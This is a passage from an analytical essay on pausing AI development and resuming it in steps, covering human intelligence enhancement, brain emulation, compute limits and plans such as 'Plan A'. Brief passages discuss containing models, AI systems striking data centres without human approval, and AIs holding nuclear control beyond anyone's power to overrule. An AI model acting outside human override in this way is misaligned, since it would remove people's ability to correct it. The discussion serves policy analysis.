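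Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that smarter people would be better at knowing when they were wrong. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who felt close to turning lead into gold and could not tell that feeling from real knowledge. Such mistakes are usually survivable because experiments eventually correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and expect people a step or two beyond him to notice their own rationalisations. They think such people would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and under budget unless it really would.

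This premise seems the weakest. Einstein also altered his equations to keep the universe static and spent decades resisting quantum mechanics, so his talent for finding the right theory did not make him reliable at recognizing wrong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no data on whether the ablest scientists judge their own ideas better than their colleagues do.

Yudkowsky and Soares next assume that enhanced people would share ordinary human values. They call humans "pre-aligned", because a modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else. That is a real advantage over AI, but people with human values can still favour extreme actions. John von Neumann, whom they name alongside Einstein as a model of ability, reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. They accept that an enhanced team might try to seize power. To reduce that risk,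 they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. Selecting for altruism works only with adults, since nobody can observe whether an embryo is altruistic.

Finally, the technology has to work while the halt lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it very uncertain that the plan would succeed, though they have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares would like governments to invest in other ways to end the halt as well.

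### Choosing among embryos

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), writing as tsvibt in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that would be an IQ of roughly 205, though IQ tests cannot measure that high. He estimates that about one person in a trillion would naturally be that able, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived.

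The one genetic method already on sale is embryo selection. Doctors fertilise several eggs, and a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. A program then adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest one. Compared with choosing at random, the average gain in IQ points is

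gain = i × r × 10.6.

Here 10.6 is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, which is smaller than the population's 15 because siblings share many genes. The correlation between the score and IQ among siblings is r, and if it were zero, the top-scoring embryo would be no better than a random one. The last factor, i, is how many standard deviations the best of a batch is expected to be above the batch's average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because extreme values are rare.

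The table gives the gain in IQ points for different accuracies, where accuracy is r², the share of the variation among siblings that the score predicts.

| Embryos | 4% accuracy | 11% accuracy | 19% accuracy | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

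The last column matches the assumptions in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which were theoretical estimates for a much better predictor than anyone had at the time. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Shulman worked on the paper as a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), so the institute's interest in enhancement is much older than its draft treaty. Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 points, because common genetic variants seemed to explain only about a third of the variation in test scores.

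### What companies can predict, and what the law allows

Real predictors are less accurate than that. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores predict up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Some of that accuracy comes from differences between families, such as income, which don't help parents choose between their own embryos. Embryo selection depends on accuracy within families, as King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* notes.

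In September 2026 the American startup Nucleus Genomics announced a predictor that it says can "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Choosing the best embryo instead of an average one would add about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated these gains at 3 and 2.5 points.

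Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variation among siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of the test. With that figure, the formula gives the same 7 and 5 points, so the company's arithmetic is sound, but its accuracy figure is in doubt. A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that an earlier service could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

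If every couple selected from one batch of embryos and raised their child's IQ by 7 points, the share of children with IQs above 145 would more than triple, from about 1 in 740. The world would have many more people able to do difficult research, but hardly anyone beyond the existing range of ability. Selecting from one batch therefore can't provide the researchers "beyond Einstein" that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

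Embryo scoring is legal in the United States, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* calls it dangerously underregulated. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use it clinically. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations consider the testing companies' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

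Editing embryos faces stricter legal limits. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui, who had edited embryos that became the first gene-edited babies. A government that wanted enhanced researchers would probably have to change its laws before using the more powerful methods.

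### Repeated selection and gene editing

Repeated selection could achieve much larger gains by fitting several generations into a few years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a procedure in which scientists would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best, and turn those cells into sperm and eggs. They would combine these to make a new batch of embryos and repeat the process before anyone started a pregnancy. Five rounds at 7 points each would add 35 points, although later rounds would probably add less as the embryos grew more alike.

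The main obstacle is that nobody can yet make working human sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. The startup Conception, whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes such work as early-stage research.

Benson-Tilsen prefers a variant that would select among cells as they divide to form sperm or eggs, which is when chromosomes are shuffled. If someone learned to do this in a laboratory dish, he estimates that $100,000 and a few months could raise an embryo's score by more than ten standard deviations. The score he uses predicts about 12% of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is about 0.35 and the expected gain is a little over three standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. That is about half of his goal, which an average couple's child could reach only with twice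 as much selection or a much better score.

These estimates also assume that the effects of genes keep adding up far outside the range of people who have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen discusses a reason to doubt this, which he calls Algernon's law: if a simple genetic change made people smarter without any drawback, evolution would probably already have spread it. He replies that selection in a laboratory can be far stronger than natural selection, and that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that needed more energy would have been a burden to people short of food, but not to well-fed ones. His reply makes large gains plausible, but it doesn't show how far the changes could go before they caused harm.

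Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* suggests that a few hundred edits to a single cell could produce someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived, if scientists knew enough of the variants that affect intelligence. This condition is demanding because editing has to change those variants themselves, whereas selection can also use variants that tend to be inherited along with them.

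Cells altered in a dish may also fail to develop properly. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks that help determine which genes will be active in the embryo, and nobody knows how to restore them fully. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. Some mistakes would also become apparent only as a child grew up. *SFF's HSEE grant round* still favours these methods over others because it considers them likely to work and useful for preventing disease, but it accepts that they are harder to refine and can help only future children.

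### Enhancing adults

Adults could consent to enhancement and start work much sooner. But editing an adult brain would mean altering billions of cells. Delivering the edits is difficult, and the editing tools can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Such a gain, if achievable, could be very valuable in someone who was already an exceptional researcher.

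Researchers would also have trouble telling whether an adult treatment worked. *FAQ*, an essay on modest forms of enhancement, argues that a key challenge is finding good reason to think a method will raise general intelligence. Someone might do better on a test after treatment without becoming better at finding flaws in alignment proposals.

A more basic problem with brain-computer interfaces is that people can already use computers, and nobody knows what a computer wired into the brain should calculate to improve someone's philosophical reasoning. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be more useful to connect distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. Existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that linking parts of one brain would take more than a million to make a major difference. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Connecting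 two people might take roughly a hundredth as many connections, but he isn't sure it would make them much better at solving philosophical problems.

Surgeons might instead transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a person's brain. Scientists cannot yet grow neurons of high enough quality, and the transplanted neurons might not integrate with the existing brain tissue.

### The thirty-year wait

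Suppose a method of enhancing embryos is ready in year 5 of a halt, and the first enhanced children are born in year 6. They would be 24 in year 30, about old enough to begin research. In the earlier example, training becomes more efficient until 16 unmonitored H100s can repeat the largest known training run in a year. If efficiency improved by 3× a year, the usual estimate, the chips could do this in year 7, when the oldest enhanced children were about one. For the chips to remain inadequate until year 30, efficiency could improve by no more than about 1.3× a year. The decade that Eichengreen and his co-authors claim for chip controls would end when the oldest children were four.

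The enhanced researchers would also need time to do the work, and Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have "a significant number of years or decades". A careful government might wait to see whether the first children were healthy before creating many more. If it waited until they were ten, the larger group would be born in year 17 and begin research in year 41.

| Stage | Year | Largest yearly efficiency gain the 16-chip rule could withstand | Chance the halt lasts, at 1% yearly risk | At 3% yearly risk |
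|---|---|---|---|---|
| First enhanced researchers begin | 30 | 1.30× | 74% | 40% |
| They have worked for ten years | 40 | 1.22× | 67% | 30% |
| The larger group has worked for ten years | 51 | 1.17× | 60% | 21% |

Governments could improve these odds by inspecting smaller clusters as training became more efficient. They could also start the biological research before a halt began, which would make every date earlier. If the enhanced children were ready for research at 18, they could begin in year 24, and efficiency could grow by almost 1.4× a year until then. Methods that work on adults would shorten the wait most, but they have the lowest expected maximum gains.

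Year 5 is itself an optimistic guess, because nobody has solved the problem of the chemical marks. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview, who had spent several years studying enhancement before moving to alignment, thought there was nowhere near enough time for even one generation. A similar objection came up in the discussion of *New cause area*, a 2026 EA Forum post, where the concern was that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, and AGI might arrive within 15. The post had argued that getting enhanced researchers ten years sooner would still reduce the risk if AGI was 40 or 50 years away.

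Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan is too slow to work during an AI race, and they think enhanced researchers would be of little use if they had to solve alignment under that pressure. The plan therefore requires a halt that lasts for decades, although they do not expect monitoring to stay effective forever. It could succeed if the treaty lasted and algorithms improved slowly, but measured trends in algorithmic efficiency make that combination look unlikely unless the research ban worked very well.

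### How scientists would emulate a brain

An emulation would not have to grow up. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of the field, distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

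Building an emulation takes three steps. Scientists first record the activity of neurons in living brains, with electrodes or with proteins that glow when a neuron fires. They then map how neurons connect by slicing and imaging a dead brain in enough detail to see individual synapses (the junctions between neurons). Finally, they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues would also put the model in a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaved like the original.

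Recording is the hardest step to scale. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. Mapping is progressing faster. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to roughly $100 in small animals. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) estimates that new imaging and tracing methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, put the cost in the billions and the time at up to 17 years.

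Existing brain models are still crude. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley used the fruit fly's wiring to reproduce its response to sugar and a grooming behavior, but they silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not learn or fly. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips, but this tested computing capacity more than it modeled anyone's mind. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, and the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

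Schons thinks a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error margin of 20 to 50 years and a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. If a halt began in 2028, the optimistic date would fall around year 20, ten years before the first enhanced children could start research, but a 20-year delay would put it after them.

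Schons also expects the first human model to combine data from many brains. It would not preserve a particular person's memories or personality, so governments could not use it to copy a scientist they trust.

### What an emulation would do to a halt

An emulated researcher would have to learn, and scientists do not know how to model that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) points out that most brain models keep the strengths of their connections fixed, so they might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Scientists understand how a neuron responds within milliseconds much better than how its connections change over hours or days. Those changes are hard to observe because imaging synapses in enough detail destroys the tissue. If the learning rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might stay coherent but gradually drift from normal human behaviour, much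 as long-term drug use can alter someone's learning and emotions. The claim that humans are pre-aligned would then no longer clearly apply to it.

The same essay estimates that an emulation thinking up to five times faster than a person would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A thousand emulated researchers would need at least 10 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to watch this hardware closely, because the chips for even one emulation could quickly complete a forbidden training run.

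Chip controls could also hinder emulations. Brains learn while they run, unlike current AI, so an emulation that formed memories would have to keep changing its stored values as it ran, which inference-only chips would restrict. Governments that had phased out training-capable chips might therefore need a special facility for emulations, like the scientific preserves in the hardwired pause.

Benson-Tilsen sees emulation as riskier than biological enhancement. A partial success could reveal how to build a more efficient AI long before anyone had faithfully emulated a human mind, and an emulation could grow beyond the limits of a skull. Developers would also have to fill gaps in the data with whatever seemed to work, which could change the emulation's values. He thinks the brain regions most involved in values differ most in structure, so they would take more work to model. A stolen and copied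 emulation could be as hard to recall as a downloadable AI model. A treaty that allowed work on emulations would therefore need to limit that research too.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that the safety case for emulations is weak and that funding them is worthwhile mainly if a global moratorium gives the technology time to mature. Schons, who began studying the subject partly in the hope that brain data could make AI share human values, is now less certain that it could.

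### Objections to enhancing people

Embryos cannot consent to enhancement. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, argued that people should consider such questions early if the technology might arrive within many people's lifetimes. Benson-Tilsen replies to the consent objection that the same methods could make a child exceptionally healthy. That is a reasonable answer once the technique is mature, but the first children would bear the risks of using it before then. They would also have no duty to do the work others had planned for them. If only one in ten chose alignment research, governments would need ten times as many children or would be tempted to pressure them.

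Access would be unequal at first. A cycle of sequencing and selecting embryos costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service, and most of the customers are rich. Genetic scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data comes from Europeans. Subsidies could make the procedure more affordable, and broader studies could improve the scores. A programme that needed only a small team of government scientists could serve its purpose without either, even if access stayed unequal.

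Intelligence may not bring wisdom. The Nucleus predictor was tested against a verbal and numerical reasoning test, but success in alignment probably also depends on judgement and on willingness to give up a favourite idea. Benson-Tilsen includes wisdom and judgement among the abilities he hopes to improve, but he would select for IQ, which he calls a very imperfect but sufficient proxy. IQ may be sufficient for finding people who can solve hard problems, but it seems less likely to be sufficient for deciding who should be trusted with superintelligence.

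Enhanced people could also make AI more dangerous. If efficiency was improving by 1.3× a year, one researcher who discovered and leaked a hundredfold saving in training compute would use up more than 17 of the 30 years. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) expects enhancement to reduce the risk overall but invites counterarguments. He also raises the reversal test, which here asks anyone who thinks smarter people would make AI more dangerous to explain why less intelligent people would not make it safer. One possible answer is that more ability would be harmful if it produced efficient algorithms before a solution to alignment.

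Another reply, from If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, is that smarter people might design better treaties even if they couldn't solve alignment, and that faster medical progress would weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who reject enhancement can still support a halt and argue later about whether to ban or subsidise it.

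If enhanced researchers said they had solved alignment, ordinary officials would have to decide whether to believe people much smarter than themselves. AI-written alignment research poses a similar problem, because it can persuade reviewers who are unable to check it. Enhanced researchers could earn some trust by making hundreds of predictions about ordinary science and engineering and letting others count the mistakes. But researchers who predicted well in those fields might still be wrong about superintelligence. The United States and China would each probably want their own enhanced scientists to confirm the solution, and if one country had none, it might treat the other's programme as a reason to leave the treaty.

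## Resuming AI development in steps

Even if officials believed alignment was solved, they would still have to decide how fast to lift the limits. The danger in lifting them all at once is overhang, the gap between what the treaty permits and what has become technically possible.

### Closing a thousandfold gap

Suppose the limit is still 10^24 FLOP after some years, and developers have enough chips for a run a thousand times larger. Such a gap is plausible, because the largest run Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 was already 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft. If governments dropped the limit, a developer with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months, and one with a million could finish it in a month. Before any halt, when training compute was growing 4× a year, the same increase would have taken five years.

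Governments could instead triple the limit every year. Six steps would raise it 729-fold and seven would raise it 2,187-fold, so the gap would close at the seventh step. But if training efficiency also triples every year, each step would raise effective compute ninefold. Without a halt, training compute growing 4× a year and efficiency growing 3× would raise it about 12× a year, so this schedule would be almost as fast as having no halt. After seven steps, a training run at the limit would match one that used 4.8 million times the original limit with the old methods.

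To hold the effective increase to a factor of s each year, the council would have to multiply the limit by s/g, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If both are 3, the limit should stay the same. If g is 3 and the council wants only a doubling, it has to cut the limit by a third every year. If restrictions on research had lowered g to 1.3, the council could raise the limit 2.3-fold a year and still keep the effective increase to threefold.

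A fixed limit, however, leaves a gap between the largest permitted run and the largest feasible one, and a member that left the treaty could exploit all of it. The gap might also grow. A limit that tripled annually would need nine steps to catch up if the largest feasible run grew by 1.3× a year, which is roughly how fast chips are getting cheaper, and would never catch up if it grew by 4× a year. Governments that wanted both small steps and a shrinking gap would have to restrict the number of chips, as MIRI's draft lets the council do.

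### Whether pauses lead to sudden growth

Researchers disagree about whether AI would surge after a pause. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, paused a clear trend, and growth then rapidly caught up with the old trend because some important input had kept improving. He found no good example.

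The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. Speeds did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. The record had little economic or military value, so nobody had much reason to put a jet engine in a car sooner. Heninger also looked at Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. People drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but he could not find data on production costs.

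He suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). Strict guidelines replaced it a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. A ban also drives investors and skilled workers into other fields. And if AI developers buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them.

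These reasons are only partly reassuring. The first makes a gradual exit more likely but does not make a sudden one safe. The last depends on the treaty's terms: MIRI's draft leaves inference largely unrestricted, so chipmakers could keep selling chips that can also train models, whereas a hardwired pause would switch production to inference-only chips. A reader of the study objected that AI Impacts had compared AI with technologies whose progress was limited by the pace of research into the technology itself, while AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper.

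A more basic problem is that the study looked for gaps that opened during a pause, whereas a limit far below the existing frontier creates a gap on the first day. Heninger thinks overhang should not be the default expectation but is plausible and worth considering. It seems worth planning for if a government is lifting a limit as low as MIRI's.

### One international project above the limit

Governments could control the steps by letting only one developer take them. Scher and colleagues include a cautious global project under international monitoring among their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also includes an international AI laboratory. All other developers would stay under the old limit, so inspectors would keep doing the same work, with one more site to watch.

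Under MIRI's draft, the council would authorise each step by consensus. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the evidence that a centralised project might produce. The project's staff would report at regular intervals, whenever training passed a compute threshold, and whenever they detected a worrying capability. The project would continually assess whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, and could still abandon rapid development if it was not. Development would have to stop if risk exceeded defined levels, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

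A single project is easier to pause than ten competing companies. But a pause does not erase what the staff have learned, and the host country could seize the site. Members would also have to agree on who could give the models orders.

Barnett and Scher used their own judgement to rate the risks of a related idea, a national AI project run by the United States. They rated the risk of misuse as low, because one organisation could enforce safeguards and keep the technology from spreading, but rated the risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in (bad values or a bad regime becoming permanent) as high. For a halt, they rated lock-in as medium and the other three risks as low. Joint ownership should reduce the danger of war, since neither power would fear that the other was about to win. It would reduce the risk of lock-in less, because whoever controlled the project would control the only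 AI above the limit. After three threefold steps, the project could use 27 times as much compute as anyone else. If it also kept three years of better methods secret, its effective advantage would be 729-fold.

### Plan A: slow development under supervision

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they need. Plan A, which needs the most, relies on strong international cooperation to provide about ten years of slow, controlled progress with heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months.

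In July 2026 the AI Futures Project turned Plan A into a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its aim, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

In the scenario's first step, countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the next steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can audit. In the early 2030s, existing companies resume training under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. They pause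 again in the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those models to work on alignment. Change is still fast under these limits. By that point economic output doubles about once a year and just 8% of Americans still have a paid job, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Each step needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. For the models that work on alignment during the second pause, the argument depends mainly on containment. A model does not have to be trustworthy if it cannot escape its data centre and if people and other AI systems watch everything it does. Alexander accepts that this would not work for a superintelligence, which is why the scenario postpones building one until alignment is solved.

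Plan A's supporters prefer this to a full halt because they do not expect any agreement to last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It also gives a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal or be on course to do so. If the 50% came from a constant yearly risk, that risk would be 6.7%, and only one agreement in eight would survive the 30 years needed for the first enhanced children to start research.

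The same author gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments follow Plan A well for ten years, 50% for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by strict compute caps, and 20% for no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the 95% assumes that the deal works as written. The scenario expresses sympathy for a full halt, which it calls Plan S, and says people should prefer it insofar as they think the deal is stable and more capable AI would not help much with safety early on.

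### Who decides in Plan A

The scenario is vague about who approves a step. National regulators oversee their own companies, and governments settle disputes among themselves. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release, which would undermine safety cases that depend on studying a finished model. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to a ban.

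*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements normally exist to replace such bargaining with procedures. Governments might refuse to make their economies vulnerable to each other without knowing how they would settle disagreements. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even case-by-case negotiation would be better than the current situation. The reply is fair, but a government that cannot predict how the next step will be decided still has a reason to prepare for the deal to fail.

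The bargaining would start before the deal was signed. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

### Destroying the chips to reverse a step

Plan A allows the number of chips to grow. Its supporters think it is safer to improve AI with more compute than with better algorithms, because inspectors can guard chips more easily than they can keep ideas secret. Extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. But if the deal collapsed, all those chips would be available for a race.

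Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI, becomes about five times faster with every tenfold increase in compute. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also know of dangerous algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and anyone who broke the agreement could adopt them at once.

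In the scenario, the United States and China rely on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China builds its own in Canada, close to the United States, so each country can destroy the other's chips. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted signal. If the deal fails, both countries fall back on smaller reserves of chips that match the balance of power before the deal.

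Forethought doubts that governments would carry this out. The plan only works if governments are willing to destroy a rival's chips, but a government that did so would lose its own in retaliation. Fear of retaliation supports nuclear deterrence because it discourages attacks, but here it would discourage governments from carrying out the plan. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both countries fell back on their reserves. The two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and most robots to prevent a quick recovery.

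Detecting a violation would be harder than detecting a missile launch, and a delay of days could be fatal if the intelligence explosion took only two weeks. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat of bombing more credible, but a false alarm could then lead the systems to destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene.

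The alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. In the earlier example, the limit would stay fixed and the threefold step would come from gains in efficiency. Better software would be more likely to reach covert projects, and it might produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software, because governments could add chips later and would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. That argument is strong if the agreement has only an even chance of lasting ten years.

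### Thresholds that redirect research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a much lighter arrangement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues (August 2026), responds to the AI company employees who had asked governments to help pace automated AI development. If pacing becomes necessary, the first step would be to define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

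Development would continue until it reached a threshold, so nobody would have to authorise a step. The evidence would come mostly from companies. Fist and colleagues want them to disclose how much of their research they have automated and how they manage the risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to give the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

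This policy is designed for the United States in a world without a halt, and Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the costs. But a similar rule could follow a halt and continue to slow development after governments had raised the compute limit. It would target the activity most likely to cause a sudden jump more directly than a compute limit would. It would also be easier to evade, because inspectors can count chips but would have to rely on companies to say what their AI researchers were doing. Fist and colleagues propose funding better verification technology so that rival countries could eventually check each other.

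| | Joint project | Plan A | Redirected research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises a step | The council, by consensus | National regulators, then bargaining between governments | Nobody, until a company crosses a threshold |
| Evidence | Reports at compute thresholds and on worrying capabilities | A safety case for each system | Company disclosures and incident reports |
| What reverses or slows it | An emergency pause | Disabling or destroying chips | Incentives to change research priorities |
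| Monitoring | The old inspections, plus oversight of the project | Nearly all chips and most AI use | Mainly disclosure |

### Pressure to take the next step

Each approval would make the next one harder to refuse, because companies would already have built data centres and hired staff for the next step. If that pressure lowered each assessment's chance of being correct from 95% to 90%, the chance that seven in a row were correct would fall from 70% to 48%.

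Yearly steps would also leave only six to eight months to study one model before training the next, if a large training run takes four to six months, as Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra. The council could avoid this by timing each increase in the limit from the completion of the safety work instead of setting a fixed date.

A joint project would have no competitors, but its staff and leaders would still want their work to continue. Giving technical staff the right to call a pause would help only if they could use it without ending their careers, so someone outside the project should also have to approve each step. Under the Institute for Progress proposal, a company close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute how it was defined and to argue that people were still doing the important research.

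Plan A would reduce the pressure by making all training code and algorithms public. Companies would gain less from an advance because competitors could quickly copy it, and outsiders could check whether a safety case was sound. Openness should also let more companies and countries build advanced AI, making it harder for one group to dominate. But it would help covert projects too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to them in usable form, compared with 7% under the most secretive option, in which outsiders would learn almost nothing relevant to safety. Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research that others could copy, so the author proposes large public subsidies.

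### Preparing for the next increase

Steps that depend on evidence give developers no fixed date to prepare for, and small steps leave them less to gain from preparing. If the limit tripled, a country with enough chips for a run a thousand times the old limit could legally do a run only 0.3% that size. The rest of its stockpile would be useful only if the agreement collapsed or the country meant to break it. If inspectors saw a member buying far more chips than the next step required, they would have an early warning.

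They would not get that warning in Plan A, where everyone is supposed to build more chips. In a joint project, members could prepare by sending their best scientists, who would learn the new methods and could use them at home if their government left the project. A rule based on automated research could also cause a rush, as companies automated as much as possible before it took effect.

### Monitoring after the limits are lifted

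Raising the limit could make inspections harder. Suppose that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a dangerous covert project. If the world had 10 million, inspectors would have to account for 99% of them to rule one out. If it had a billion, they would have to account for 99.99%. More efficient training would raise the required percentage further, because a covert project would need fewer chips.

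The inspections could also become more intrusive. In Plan A, governments would have physical access to most of what passes through AI systems, when nearly all business and politics might depend on them. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that companies kept no record of users' requests. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. It would be wise to settle how much to allow before building the system, because governments would have little reason to give up such access once they had it.

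Disclosure rules would be much easier to accept permanently, but they could not rule out a rival's secret project. Governments that had lifted every limit might keep inspecting large data centres to check that everyone was still following agreed safety measures.

Plan A eventually hands part of this job to AI. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the models are aligned, governments give them control of matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can start a war or break the deal. Leaders, elected or not, continue to make ordinary policy. Alexander would then let the AIs take until 2100 to build superintelligence if they thought they needed that long. If the same systems enforced the agreement, monitoring could continue for as long as they kept running. But if people had been wrong about the AIs' alignment, there might be nobody left with the power to overrule them.
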